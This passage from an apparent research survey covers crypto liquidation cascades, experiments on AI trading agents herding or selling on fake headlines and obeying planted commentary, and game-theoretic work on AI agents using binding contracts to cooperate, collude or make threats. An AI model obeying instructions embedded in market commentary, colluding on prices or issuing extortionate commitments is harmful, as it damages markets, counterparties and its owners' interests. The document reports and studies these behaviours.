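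The study has one author and covers one exchange. It also doesn't measure feedback between exchanges, which could be its most important gap. Traders quickly spread a price fall from one exchange to the next by buying a token where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. If forced sales on Binance lower the price of Bitcoin, the fall looks like an outside shock in data from Hyperliquid alone.

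A simplified example shows how large the difference could be. Suppose five identical exchanges share one price, and each dollar of forced selling on any of them triggers 20 cents of forced selling on each of the five. Someone who studied only one exchange would measure a λ of 0.2, but λ for all five together would be 1, the point at which the chain no longer dies out.

### Forced sales on Aave and Compound

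Studies of blockchain lenders find that price falls spread between exchanges. *Systemic fragility in decentralized markets* (Lehar and Parlour, 2022) covers 42,324 forced sales on Aave and Compound from September 2018 to May 2022, worth nearly $2.5 billion. Most were small, with a median of $3,586.

In one routine example, on 12 May 2022, a bot repaid $39,330 of a borrower's debt and received 22.80 ether in return. It immediately sold 21.50 ether to recover its money and paid a network fee of 0.85 ether, leaving a profit of 0.45 ether, or about $879. The same bot closed out 42 other loans that day.

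Lehar and Parlour could see which liquidators had used flash loans and therefore had to sell the collateral immediately. These sales lowered the price on the exchange where they took place, then on others, including exchanges that don't run on a blockchain. Oracles picked up the lower prices, which led to more forced sales. Lehar and Parlour also identified 227 waves of at least 20 forced sales each.

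Part of the price fall was permanent, which is odd because traders learn nothing new about a token's worth from a forced sale when the loan and its limit are already visible on the blockchain. Borrowed money may have been holding the price up, so the price stayed lower once the borrowers were gone. Alternatively, at least for the large waves, the bad news that caused the first fall may still have been depressing the price.

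These results are compatible with the low λ on Hyperliquid. Lehar and Parlour show that forced sales cause further forced sales, which is true whenever λ is above zero, but they don't estimate how many. Even a market with a λ of 0.1 would have a weak feedback loop. Their evidence makes it likely that λ for the whole market in October 2025 was higher than Garcia Seuma's figure for one exchange, but nobody knows by how much.

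Measuring k is hard even with public data. *Mitigating Decentralized Finance Liquidations with Reversible Call Options* (2023) covers 48,364 forced sales on the same two lenders. According to the paper, a precise estimate would require a model of how easy it was to trade on many exchanges at the moment of each sale, so it instead reports the immediate price drop in cases where the liquidator sold the collateral straight away.

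D is easier to estimate, because the loans and their limits are public. *Liquidations* (Perez, Werner and colleagues, 2020) found that a price change of only 3% could expose more than $10 million of loans on Compound to forced sale, or over $3 million for each 1%. Qin and colleagues calculated that if ether had repeated its 43% fall in April 2021, $1.07 billion of collateral on MakerDAO would have been put up for sale. That is an average of about $25 million for each 1%, although the limits would not have been evenly spread.

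Forced sales can also damage a lender without moving the price. Suppose a loan of $98 has $100 of collateral. A liquidator repays half the debt, $49, and takes $51.45 of collateral, which includes a 5% bonus. The remaining $49 of debt is no longer fully covered, because only $48.55 of collateral is left. Each further sale with the same bonus widens the gap relative to the remaining debt.

*Toxic Liquidation Spirals* (2022) describes a real cascade on the lending platform Aave. In November 2022, the trader Avraham Eisenberg used stablecoins as collateral to borrow 92 million CRV tokens from Aave, then worth $38 million. The token's price swung wildly, Aave's program liquidated the position on 22 November, and Aave was left with $1.78 million of debt that nobody would repay. Several other large lenders had rules that could produce the same spiral.

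Newer lending programs may cope better with forced selling. *Automated Risk Management Mechanisms in DeFi Lending Protocols* compared versions of Aave and Compound between 2021 and 2024. According to Zbandut and Goldstein's summary of its results, a 1% increase in forced selling was associated with a 0.01% fall in the money held by the lender on older versions and a 0.07% rise on newer ones. The newer programs had stricter limits on risky collateral, but they also ran on a faster and cheaper blockchain, so we can't tell from the comparison which change helped. The effects are also tiny, and a correlation across ordinary days is weak evidence about a severe crash.

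### Did anything give warning?

Some theories of sudden change suggest that a market should show warning signs before a crash. As a system approaches a tipping point, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its fluctuations should grow larger and each reading should more closely resemble the previous one.

In a July 2026 study, Garcia Seuma looked for these signs before seven Bitcoin crashes between 2022 and 2025, including the October 2025 crash. Garcia Seuma tested the price and several measures of trading and borrowing, each with 39 combinations of settings, because a signal that appears with only a few settings may be a fluke.

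Different warning signs preceded the crashes of August 2024 and October 2025, so an alarm based on one crash would have missed the other. Before the October 2025 crash, successive readings of the balance between buy and sell orders became more alike in 29 of the 39 tests, and those of the total value of open positions did so in 23. The same change appeared in the price in only 4. Before the August 2024 crash, it appeared in the price in 28 tests, in open positions in 3 and in the order balance in 1.

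No measure showed this sign before all seven crashes. The price showed it before five, but not before those of February and October 2025, which both followed sudden tariff news. A surprise announcement may leave no time for strain to build up. However, the April 2025 crash also followed tariff news, and the price did show the sign before it. Larger fluctuations were no more useful, because they are also common in ordinary markets.

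In all six crashes with the necessary data, the balance between buy and sell orders became less variable beforehand, perhaps because trading had become persistently one-sided. Garcia Seuma compared the crashes with 300 ordinary dates and found that the pattern across all six was very unlikely to be due to chance. But two of the six looked no different from many ordinary days on this measure, so it would be a poor warning sign.

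The August study found another reason why warnings are hard to get. In six of the seven crashes, the prices of different cryptocurrencies began to move almost in step suddenly, rather than gradually over several days. Investors who had spread their money across many tokens would have lost most of the protection this gave them just when they needed it.

Simple measures taken beforehand also didn't predict how severe a crash would become. Garcia Seuma tried the amount of borrowing, how easily sales moved the price, and the two combined (the failed test of λ described earlier). A full map of the prices at which exchanges would close positions might work better, because it would show which clusters of those prices lay in the path of a fall, but the study couldn't test one. Anyone can draw such a map for a public lender, as Perez and colleagues and Qin and colleagues did in rough form. A map of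 the whole market would also need data from exchanges such as Binance, which has stopped publishing its detailed records of forced sales.

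## Do AI agents make cascades worse than simple programs do?

Whether AI agents make cascades worse than simple programs do depends on the program. In simulations, agents steady a market when they have good information and disrupt it when they all rely on the same false report. A fake headline can mislead an agent but not a program that follows fixed rules and doesn't use news. In one simulated market, though, ordinary stop-loss orders caused far deeper crashes than the agents had caused when there were no such orders. Nobody seems to have measured how AI agents affect cascades in real markets.

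### Why it matters whether agents agree

A group of traders can be steadier than any one of its members because some traders' excess buying can offset others' excess selling. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) worked out how much of this benefit disappears when the traders think alike.

Each agent's order can be split into two parts. The corrective part responds to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, and pushes the price towards that value. The non-corrective part is everything else, such as a reaction to a recent trend, a gloomy article or a shortage of cash. This second part isn't necessarily a mistake, but it can keep the price away from the true value if many agents share it.

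Let σ² be the variance of one agent's non-corrective part, which measures how widely it swings. Let ρ be the average correlation between two agents' non-corrective parts, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. For N agents, the variance of the average is:

(1−ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

This formula comes from squaring the sum of the N parts. The square contains N products that pair an agent with itself, which contribute σ² each, and N(N−1) products that pair two different agents, which contribute ρσ² each. Dividing the total by N² gives the variance of the average.

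The first term shrinks as more agents join, but the second stays the same. Suppose the non-corrective part of each agent's order is typically 10 shares, either bought or sold. The table shows the typical size of the total imbalance between these purchases and sales.

| Number of agents | Surplus in shares if ρ = 0 | Surplus in shares if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 711 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 70,714 |

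With 10,000 agents, the correlated crowd produces a surplus about 70 times as large, and it is this surplus that moves the price.

The formula isn't specific to AI. Copies of a fixed program with the same inputs do the same thing, so their ρ is 1. AI agents would therefore add to the danger only if they behaved more alike than the people and assorted programs they replaced.

### Do different AI models react alike?

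Ross and colleagues gave seven AI models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between price and value, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged five answers per scenario and estimated how strongly each model responded to the gap. They then compared the behaviour that this response didn't explain for all 21 pairs of models.

The better two models did on general tests of ability, the more alike their non-corrective behaviour was. Whether the same company had built both made no clear difference. For the whole group, ρσ² was 0.010, about half the variance of a single model, so ρ was close to the 0.5 in the table. If this holds more widely, regulators couldn't remove the risk by having banks buy their AI from different companies.

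The 21 pairs are weaker evidence than 21 independent pairs would be, because each model appears in six of them and one unusual model could shift the result. Averaging five answers also removes much of the randomness in a model's decisions, so agents that each act on a single answer would probably behave less alike. Some of the similarity may come from sensible decisions. If two models both trade less in a volatile market, the method can count that as correlated non-corrective behaviour.

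Forecasting experiments support the same conclusion. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to estimate the probabilities of 568 real events. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, while earlier research typically found 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

That comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Spiro measured an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so when something surprising happens, everyone who thought it unlikely makes a similar error. A fair comparison would need people to answer the same questions with the same information.

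*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) expresses correlation as the number of independent forecasters that would be worth as much as N correlated ones. The formula above gives this number as N divided by 1 + (N−1)ρ. In the paper's simulated betting market, ten copies of a small model had a ρ of 0.70, which made them worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. A thousand copies would be worth hardly any more. The market of ten was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than one copy alone.

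One cause may be preference optimization, the training that makes models pleasant to use. Developers show a model pairs of answers and train it to favour the one that people or another model preferred. Begin and colleagues compared the same models before and after this step and found that ρ rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. The questions came from a quiz about common misconceptions, where models may be especially likely to share mistakes.

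Mixing different models reduced ρ to 0.40 and raised the value of ten agents to that of about 2.2 independent forecasters. This is consistent with the findings of Ross and colleagues, who did not compare a model with copies of itself. Two models from different companies can be much more alike than two people are, but less alike than two copies of one model.

Having several models in a market doesn't guarantee varied orders, because the models may not all trade. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) simulated markets with the same mix of agents, five from each of three small models. When an announcement of layoffs stated only the facts, agents running the model Mistral placed 17.5% of the orders. When the announcement also explained the layoffs, the Mistral agents placed 57.4%, and the agents as a group went from 54 more sell orders than buy orders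 to 55 more buy orders than sell orders.

Li and Bandyopadhyay also ran markets in which every agent used the same model. After an announcement that a company would issue new shares, agents in the all-Mistral markets only bought and those in the all-Qwen markets only sold. In the mixed markets, orders were completely one-sided in just 4 of 30 cases. So mixing models did make orders less one-sided in that experiment, although the wording of an announcement could undo some of the benefit.

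Models from different companies can also share habits unrelated to news. In Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market that Microsoft researchers released in 2025, customers' AI agents ordered from businesses' AI agents. All the models tended to accept the first offer they received, which gave speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. If many customers' agents share this habit, they could all order from whichever supplier replies first.

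### When agents steady a market

Behaving alike is useful if the agents are right. In their second experiment, Ross and colleagues simulated a market for one asset over 100 rounds. The asset's true value jumped from $100 to $120 a third of the way through, then fell to $90. Some traders bought and sold at random, and the rest were AI agents that received a rough estimate of the value.

For all three models tested, the more AI agents there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value. When every trader was an AI agent, the average pricing error was about $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

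Ross and colleagues attribute the ranking to what they call gap sensitivity, the number of extra shares an agent buys for each dollar the price is too low. It was about 1.5 for Gemini and 1.15 for Sonnet. Sonnet, the most capable of the three on general tests, corrected the price most slowly because it traded most cautiously. Three models are too few to establish a general rule, but the explanation makes sense.

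The experiment shows that AI agents beat random trading, which is a weak test. Given an estimate of the value, even a one-line program can push the price in the right direction by buying below the estimate and selling above it. An AI agent's advantage should lie in working out the value when nobody supplies it, or in noticing that something is wrong with the estimate.

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) tested whether agents follow the crowd by repeating an earlier experiment with AI models in place of the original 32 finance professionals. Traders dealt in an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each received a private hint about its value that was right 70% of the time, and could see what earlier traders had done. The AI models acted on their own hint in 61–97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46–51% for the professionals.

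Herding here means ignoring your own information to copy others, which can inflate a bubble. AI agents look safer than people by that measure, but the traders in the experiment had different hints. If thousands of agents instead read the same news and each relies on its own reading, they may all sell at once without copying one another.

The independence also came partly from a mistake. In one case, most earlier traders had bought and the price had reached 62. The model considered only its hint, so it valued the asset at 70 if the hint was good and 30 if it was bad. With the information from the earlier purchases included, the correct values were 96 and 83, both above the price, so the best decision was to buy either way.

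In a 2026 presentation of the study, Hansen and Lee reported that when they explained to the models how to maximise profit, the models followed the crowd in 47% of decisions because it was profitable. The models never did this in the corresponding test without the explanation. People who run trading agents presumably want to maximise profit, so the less independent version may be more realistic.

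Like people, the models were also misled when colours clashed with their usual meanings. They acted on their hint 99% of the time when green meant good news and red meant bad news. When Hansen and Lee swapped the colours, this fell to 51%, and in a quarter of decisions the models did the opposite of what the hint implied. A simple program would have treated the colours as arbitrary labels.

Bubbles are a harder test, because a rising price can make people expect further rises. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that AI traders relied more on an asset's underlying value than people do and did not reproduce the large bubbles seen in human experiments. The paper's broader conclusion, that LLM agents do not trade like people, no longer holds for every model.

 

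*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* found calm markets, but *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) found a wide range of behaviour among 15 models. In its market, six agents forecast the price of an asset that pays $3 a period, while cash earns 5% interest, so the asset is worth $60. The current price is the average forecast plus $3, divided by 1.05. If everyone forecasts $60, the price is exactly $60. If everyone forecasts $100, the price is about $98, so a shared forecast can nearly come true even when it is far above what the asset is worth.

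Some advanced models settled on the true value, while others produced bubbles of more than five times that value. When Saxena and colleagues mixed the models, the same set-up could produce no bubbles in one run and repeated bubbles in the next. The advanced models also began to follow trends when they traded among trend followers, which could earn them more money but made prices swing more. A fixed program that always bet on the true value would have earned less there, but it would have pulled the price back toward that value.

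### When agents share a false belief

In their third experiment, Ross and colleagues put the AI agents back in the first simulated market and also gave every agent eight pieces of commentary to read each round. In one version, the commentary was a mix of ordinary remarks, and the agents still kept the price close to the true value. In the other, all eight pieces claimed that the estimate of the value was 25–30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower figure.

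If the true value has just risen to $120 while the price is still $100, an agent that relies on the commentary values the asset at less than $100, so it sells when it should buy. With only AI agents in the market, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time. With the ordinary commentary, all the models had always traded in the right direction.

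The test conditions were severe. The misleading commentary included instructions to the agents, so some of the damage came from obedience rather than poor judgement. The commentary was also unanimous and constant, and there were no informed traders to profit from the mistake. Ross and colleagues ran each condition only three times. They also varied the proportion of AI agents rather than their number, so they haven't yet tested the formula's prediction about what happens as the number of agents in a market grows.

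*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) used a more realistic falsehood. It gave three newer models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash) a holding of 300 shares and one unsourced headline about an investigation into the company's accounts. Luna sold in 77% of cases and the other two in every case, and they nearly always sold everything.

The models differed more on hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three sold after a fake press release that had cost the company Emulex $2.2 billion of its market value within 16 minutes in 2000. After a false 2013 report of explosions at the White House, DeepSeek and Gemini nearly always sold, but Luna usually held and replied that the news needed confirmation. Gemini sold much less often when the report named Barack Obama, apparently because it recognized the hoax from its training data, which is no help against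 a new hoax.

Wang and Saxena then put hundreds of agents with these habits into a simulated market alongside traders who bought whenever the price fell below the true value. Each agent made a decision every four minutes. The table shows the average deepest price fall with no agents and with 400 agents of each kind.

| First shock | No agents | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake headline | 0.1% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.5% |
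| Sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes | 2.6% | 2.6% | 6.7% | 4.6% |
| Sale of 220,000 shares over five minutes | 9.2% | 9.2% | 17.3% | 10.8% |

The 400 agents held 120,000 shares in total, the same number sold in the second row. The sale in the second row lowered the price by only 2.6% because it took ten minutes. The agents sold within about four minutes of the headline, too fast for the other traders to absorb. Most of this selling was a response to a common shock rather than a chain reaction, since each agent sold because of the headline.

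Timing therefore mattered a lot. When each agent had its own decision cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a fall of at least 5% in only 13% of runs, instead of all of them. With 600 agents, this happened in 97% of runs. Mixing the three models hardly helped, because they all sold in response to the headline.

Selling on such news can be reasonable for one investor, who may get out before the price drops. But when everyone sells together, the price can fall below the true value, even if the news is correct. When the true value fell by 8%, the agents pushed the price roughly 10% below the new value.

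### Agents compared with simple programs

The last two rows of the table are closer to the cascades described earlier because the agents had only the price to react to. Luna ignored price changes, so it added nothing to the fall. DeepSeek often sold once its shares had lost money, and it nearly doubled the largest crash, from 9.2% to 17.3%. Nobody forced these agents to sell, but the branching formula still gives a rough estimate of the feedback, with a λ of about 0.47 for DeepSeek, 0.15 for Gemini and zero for Luna.

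Wang and Saxena also gave the accounts a simple program, a stop-loss order that sold everything after a 3% loss. In 400 of 450 runs, the automatic sales set off a chain reaction that cut the price by more than half. None of the AI models did nearly as much damage by itself.

The comparison makes stop-loss orders look somewhat worse than they are, because every account had the same 3% limit. Real investors choose different limits, which spreads out the sales. But limits can also cluster, as they did in the October 2025 crash.

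Unlike a stop-loss order, an AI agent can decide to hold or buy when a price falls. Gemini often bought after a fall if its position was new. But the owner can't be sure what the agent will decide, and a regulator couldn't map such decisions in advance the way it could map stop-loss orders or borrowers' limits.

Agents that take four minutes to decide are also much slower than trading bots, which gives buyers some time to arrive. This protection may not last. When Wang and Saxena let the DeepSeek agents decide every minute, the largest crash deepened to 35.9%.

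In a simulated market five times as deep, 1,500 agents were enough for the headline to cause a crash in every run. That is about 1% of the more than 150,000 accounts for trading by agents that Robinhood had reported by September 2026. In practice, though, those agents would all have to own the same stock, read the same headline and sell everything at about the same time. The simulated market was also thinly traded, and the researchers chose its depth.

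### AI as the source of the first shock

AI can start a cascade without making any trades. In June 2026, the price of the cryptocurrency Zcash fell after an AI-assisted discovery of a bug. News of a flaw gives holders a reason to sell, and their selling can trigger forced sales. Every step after the discovery could involve only people and fixed programs.

This is a clearer difference between AI and simple programs than anything in the trading experiments. A liquidation bot can exploit a rule it was written for, but it can't read unfamiliar code and find a new weakness. Finding the bug may still help in the long run, since a thief might otherwise find it first.

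The Bank of England worries about this kind of shock to the whole financial system. In *Agents of change*, a June 2026 speech, its deputy governor for financial stability named AI's ability to find and exploit software flaws as her most immediate concern (Breeden, 2026). She warned that attackers can study a published repair to learn what it fixes, then attack firms that haven't installed it. She wanted authorities to prepare for disruption at several firms at once. Repairs can also cause disruption, as a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike did in 2024.

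### What the authorities fear and what they have tested

Breeden feared that trading agents would respond alike to the same prompts or events and so amplify price swings in a crisis. The credit-rating agency Moody's has also warned about herding. Breeden acknowledged that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but thought this could change quickly.

Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee returned to the subject in November and warned that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments, which would leave banks and regulators less time to respond. This could happen even if every agent did what its owner intended. The committee still considered the use of agents in the most important financial functions to be limited.

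In a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026, 80% of the firms that completed the full questionnaire used agents to support decisions that people controlled, and 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The figures cover all kinds of work, so they don't show how many of the agents could trade.

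The Bank of England has issued warnings faster than it has produced results. In April 2026, it rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* reports that the Bank promised to test whether herding by agents could amplify sell-offs. By October, it was considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

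Its most relevant experiment is a joint project with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which AI models and rule-based programs manage portfolios under the same conditions. The researchers want to learn what makes the AI managers' decisions more or less correlated. The experiment would also compare AI models directly with simple programs, which Ross and colleagues' experiments did not do. BIS listed the project as ongoing in June 2026, and the Bank was still working on it in November.

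## Does binding code help AI agents cooperate, or help them collude and threaten?

Binding code can help AI agents cooperate, collude and threaten, because it makes a commitment believable, whether it is an offer, a pact to keep prices high or a threat. In experiments, language-model agents that could sign enforceable contracts cooperated far more than agents that could not. The case that they would also use code for threats is still mostly theoretical. Pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices high, but without using contracts.

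### A deposit that makes cooperation pay

Suppose two companies' AI agents agree to exchange data. Each agent can cooperate by sending good data or defect by sending junk. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0.

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent does better by defecting, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two self-interested agents therefore both defect and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by cooperating.

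Now suppose each agent first deposits 3 in a smart contract. The contract returns the deposit of an agent that cooperates and pays a defector's deposit to the other agent.

| An agent's choice | Earnings if the other cooperates | Earnings if the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, no contract | 3 | 0 |
| Defect, no contract | 5 | 1 |
| Cooperate, with contract | 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| Defect, with contract | 5 − 3 = 2 | 1 − 3 + 3 = 1 |

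With the contract, cooperating earns more in both columns. The agents don't need to trust each other, and if both choose sensibly, neither loses its deposit. Any deposit above 2 would work, because an agent gains 2 by cheating a partner that cooperates.

The deposit is a commitment, a restriction on one's own future choices that others can see and that cannot be undone. It depends on the contract correctly identifying who defected, which may be hard when that turns on the quality of data. If the oracle misjudged more than one in six actions, defecting against a cooperative partner would be profitable again. A larger deposit could offset some of these errors, but the agents would have to lock up more money.

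### Programs that read each other

Agents can also cooperate without a deposit if each lets the other read the program that will make its decision. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) proposed a short program that cooperates if the other player's program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise.

If both players submit this program, both earn 3. A player that submits anything else faces a partner that defects, so it earns at most 1. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only its own program.

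Readable code can also enforce many other outcomes, including bargains that are bad for one of the agents. Tennenholtz proved that players can sustain any outcome their strategies can produce, as long as each gets at least what it could secure if the others did their worst. In the data example, that minimum is 1. Two programs could therefore let one agent defect half the time while the other always cooperates, earning them 4 and 1.5 on average. The second agent would accept this because breaking the arrangement would leave it with 1 at most.

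Tennenholtz's program is also fragile, since one extra space in the other program's text would make it defect. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, designed programs that use formal logic to analyze each other's code. These programs can cooperate even if they are written differently, and they never cooperate with an opponent that defects. Because of Rice's theorem, no program can correctly predict what every possible opponent will do, but it can protect itself by defecting when it can't predict the opponent's move.

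Language models can also read code, though they make some mistakes. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed models 239 programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the programs' names and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. Newer models would probably do better, but the task was easier than judging a program that reads its opponent's code and reacts to it.

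In a second experiment, agents wrote programs to play against each other and could study the opponent's previous program before writing the next. The researchers told some agents to deceive, for example with misleading code, but those agents did not do much better than their opponents. All the agents ran on the same model, Kimi K2, so a stronger model might still deceive a weaker one.

An AI agent can't prove that it will cooperate by showing its own source code, because nobody can read a decision from a neural network's weights. It would have to hand the decision to a short program like these and show that it could not override the program later.

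### Contracts between learning agents

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) studies agents that learn by trial and error to increase their own reward. One agent proposes a contract, and any other agent can veto it. If all accept, the contract moves reward between them according to what they do. In one game, apples grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river, but cleaning earns no reward. A contract can give reward to an agent for each piece of waste it removes, so that some agents clean while others eat.

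The paper proves that if the agents can choose from a wide enough range of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives them the highest possible total reward. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, every agent's plan is still its best choice at each point in the game, which rules out threats that an agent would not want to carry out when the time came.

The proof works because the proposer can keep the whole gain, so it does best when the gain is as large as possible. In the data example, the two agents earn 6 in total if they cooperate, and the second agent would earn 1 without a contract. The first agent can propose a contract that enforces cooperation and charges the second agent 2 for signing. The second agent still ends up with 1, and the first gets 5.

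The theorem makes strong assumptions. The agents can see the full state of the game, and the contract can detect who broke the agreed plan and impose very large payments that nobody can escape. Only one agent can propose a contract. With two or more proposers, the agents' total payoff can fall short of the maximum, because an agent may choose a contract that improves its bargaining position for another agent's proposal. This is a serious limit because an open market would normally have many proposers.

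In experiments with two, four and eight agents, contracts produced the best possible total score in the prisoner's dilemma. In a traffic game, an ambulance lost 100 points for every step of delay, while each car in front of it lost only 1. The cars had little reason to make way until contracts let the ambulance compensate them, which greatly improved the total score.

The river game was harder, and with four or eight agents, ordinary training left them well short of the best result, probably because they had to learn how to respond to contracts while also learning which to propose. Christoffersen and colleagues got better results by first training the agents under random contracts before letting them propose any. The researchers also designed the contracts by hand, so the agents only had to choose one number, such as the payment for each piece of waste. Agents in a real market would have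 to work out the terms themselves.

### Language models with binding agreements

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let language models design the contract terms. They tested six models, counting Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning as two, in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent proposed payments that depended on what the players did. The agents then voted on the proposals, and the winning contract took effect only if they all accepted it.

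The table compares contracts with other ways of encouraging cooperation. It gives the average gain as a share of what the agents would have gained if everyone had cooperated. The last column comes from a simulation in which users kept switching to the models that earned more.

| Arrangement | Original mix of models | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| One game, no agreement | 7% | 2% |
| Many rounds with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
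| New partners, with records of past behaviour | 23–32% | not measured |
| A mediator that can decide for the agents | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts with payments | 80% | almost 100% |

Without an agreement, every model except the older GPT-4o defected nearly all the time. With contracts, the agents' written reasoning mostly explained cooperation as the best way to maximise their own points, which suggests that contracts didn't make them kinder. This is encouraging because people will often give their agents that goal.

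The models did not share the gains equally. With contracts, the version of Gemini without reasoning earned 114% of what it would have received if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56%, although that figure varied widely between games. Tewolde and colleagues thought Claude was sometimes too nice to models that defected.

Wyse and colleagues found that the form of the contract mattered in the board game described earlier, in which agents need each other's coloured chips. Without a contract, the agents broke 32% of their promises to pay for a partner's moves, with rates ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for a small Qwen model. When the agents could turn their agreements into structured data that the game enforced, the average total score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

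On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished in 61% of games without a contract and 79% with a structured contract. When the contract stayed in English and a judge model interpreted it, both finished in only 46% of games. The English contracts covered about as many squares as the structured ones, but the agents then made fewer of the extra trades they still needed. They often cited the contract when refusing to trade, even though it didn't cover the whole route. So an incomplete agreement can be worse than none if agents rely on it too much.

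On some boards, one player could finish alone and the other could not. The structured contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% and did not significantly change the stronger player's. But when the agents bargained over points instead of squares, only one player received any points from the other on 39% of these boards. Stronger players that made take-it-or-leave-it demands gained an average of 7.4 points from the deal. Their demands were only talk, because the agents could not bind themselves to them before the negotiation started.

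### The advantage of binding yourself first

Suppose two agents have to divide $100 and get nothing unless they agree. The first agent deploys a contract that prevents it from accepting less than $90. The second agent can now take $10 or get nothing, so if it cares only about money, it takes the $10.

The second agent has the same incentive. If it binds itself to the same demand before it sees the first agent's contract, no division can satisfy both, and the $100 goes to waste. The table shows what the first and second agents receive, assuming two flexible agents split the money equally.

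| | Second agent demands $90 | Second agent stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| First agent demands $90 | $0 and $0 | $90 and $10 |
| First agent stays flexible | $10 and $90 | $50 and $50 |

If neither agent can see what the other is doing, one equilibrium is for each to demand $90 in 80% of cases. A demand then earns $90 in the 20% of cases where the other is flexible, an average of $18. Staying flexible earns $10 in 80% of cases and $50 in the rest, which also averages $18. Neither agent can do better by changing its own odds, yet in 64% of cases both demand $90 and get nothing. Without the power to commit, they would have had $50 each.

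People have long gained from similar tactics, such as sending a tough negotiator. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that a person's preferences are hard to change, whereas the owner of an AI agent may be able to choose how readily it accepts a deal. If every owner chooses a stubborn agent, many deals that would have benefited both sides will fail. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use" because it can support treaties and trade, but also extortion and brinkmanship.

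In a commitment race, agents may bind themselves too early because they fear being second. Suppose two agents are dividing $100, and the first demands $90 before learning that the second has another offer worth $20. The second will walk away, although both would have gained from a $75/$25 split. If the first agent had waited, it could have learned about the other offer, but it would have risked facing a $90 demand from the second.

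A possible defence is to make extreme demands unprofitable. If the second agent has publicly bound itself to accept a $90 demand only half the time, the first can expect $45 from making one, which is less than it would get from an equal split. This works only if the first agent knows about the policy before it makes its own commitment. The agents also need similar ideas of what is fair. If one thinks it deserves $60 and the other insists on $50, they may still end up with nothing, even though both are trying to resist bullying.

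### Threats written as smart contracts

*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) analyzes how a game changes when players can deploy smart contracts before it starts. The paper represents the game as a tree, with a branch for every choice a player could make. A player who deploys a contract cuts off some of their own branches and can no longer choose them.

Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, give an extreme example. One player chooses whether to give a coin to a second player, who can then trigger nuclear annihilation. Without a contract, the first player keeps the coin, because the second would gain nothing by destroying them both. But if the second player can deploy a contract that triggers the destruction automatically unless the coin arrives, the first player hands it over. The contract never triggers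 the destruction, just as the deposit contract never takes a deposit from two agents that cooperate.

The owner of the coin might try to escape the threat by deploying a contract that prevents it from giving the coin away. This would work if the owner deployed first. But if the threatening player goes first, its contract can read the owner's contract and trigger the destruction if that contract blocks the transfer. In Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach's model, going first is never a disadvantage, because the first player can always deploy a contract that restricts nothing. The players deploy contracts in a known order, so the model doesn't cover the accidental clash in the $100 example.

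Rice's theorem doesn't protect the victim, because, as Landis and Schwartzbach note, the threatening contract doesn't have to analyze arbitrary code. It can require the victim to deploy one particular contract and check that the text is identical, as Tennenholtz's program does.

Working out the best contract can be very hard, however. At each two-way choice, a player's contract can leave open either branch or both, so 20 such choices allow up to about 3.5 billion contracts. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach found a fast method for games with two contracts in which everyone can see all earlier moves. With an unlimited number of contracts, they proved that the problem is among the hardest kinds of planning problem, for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. This makes it harder for an attacker to find the best threat and for a designer to show that no threat would work.

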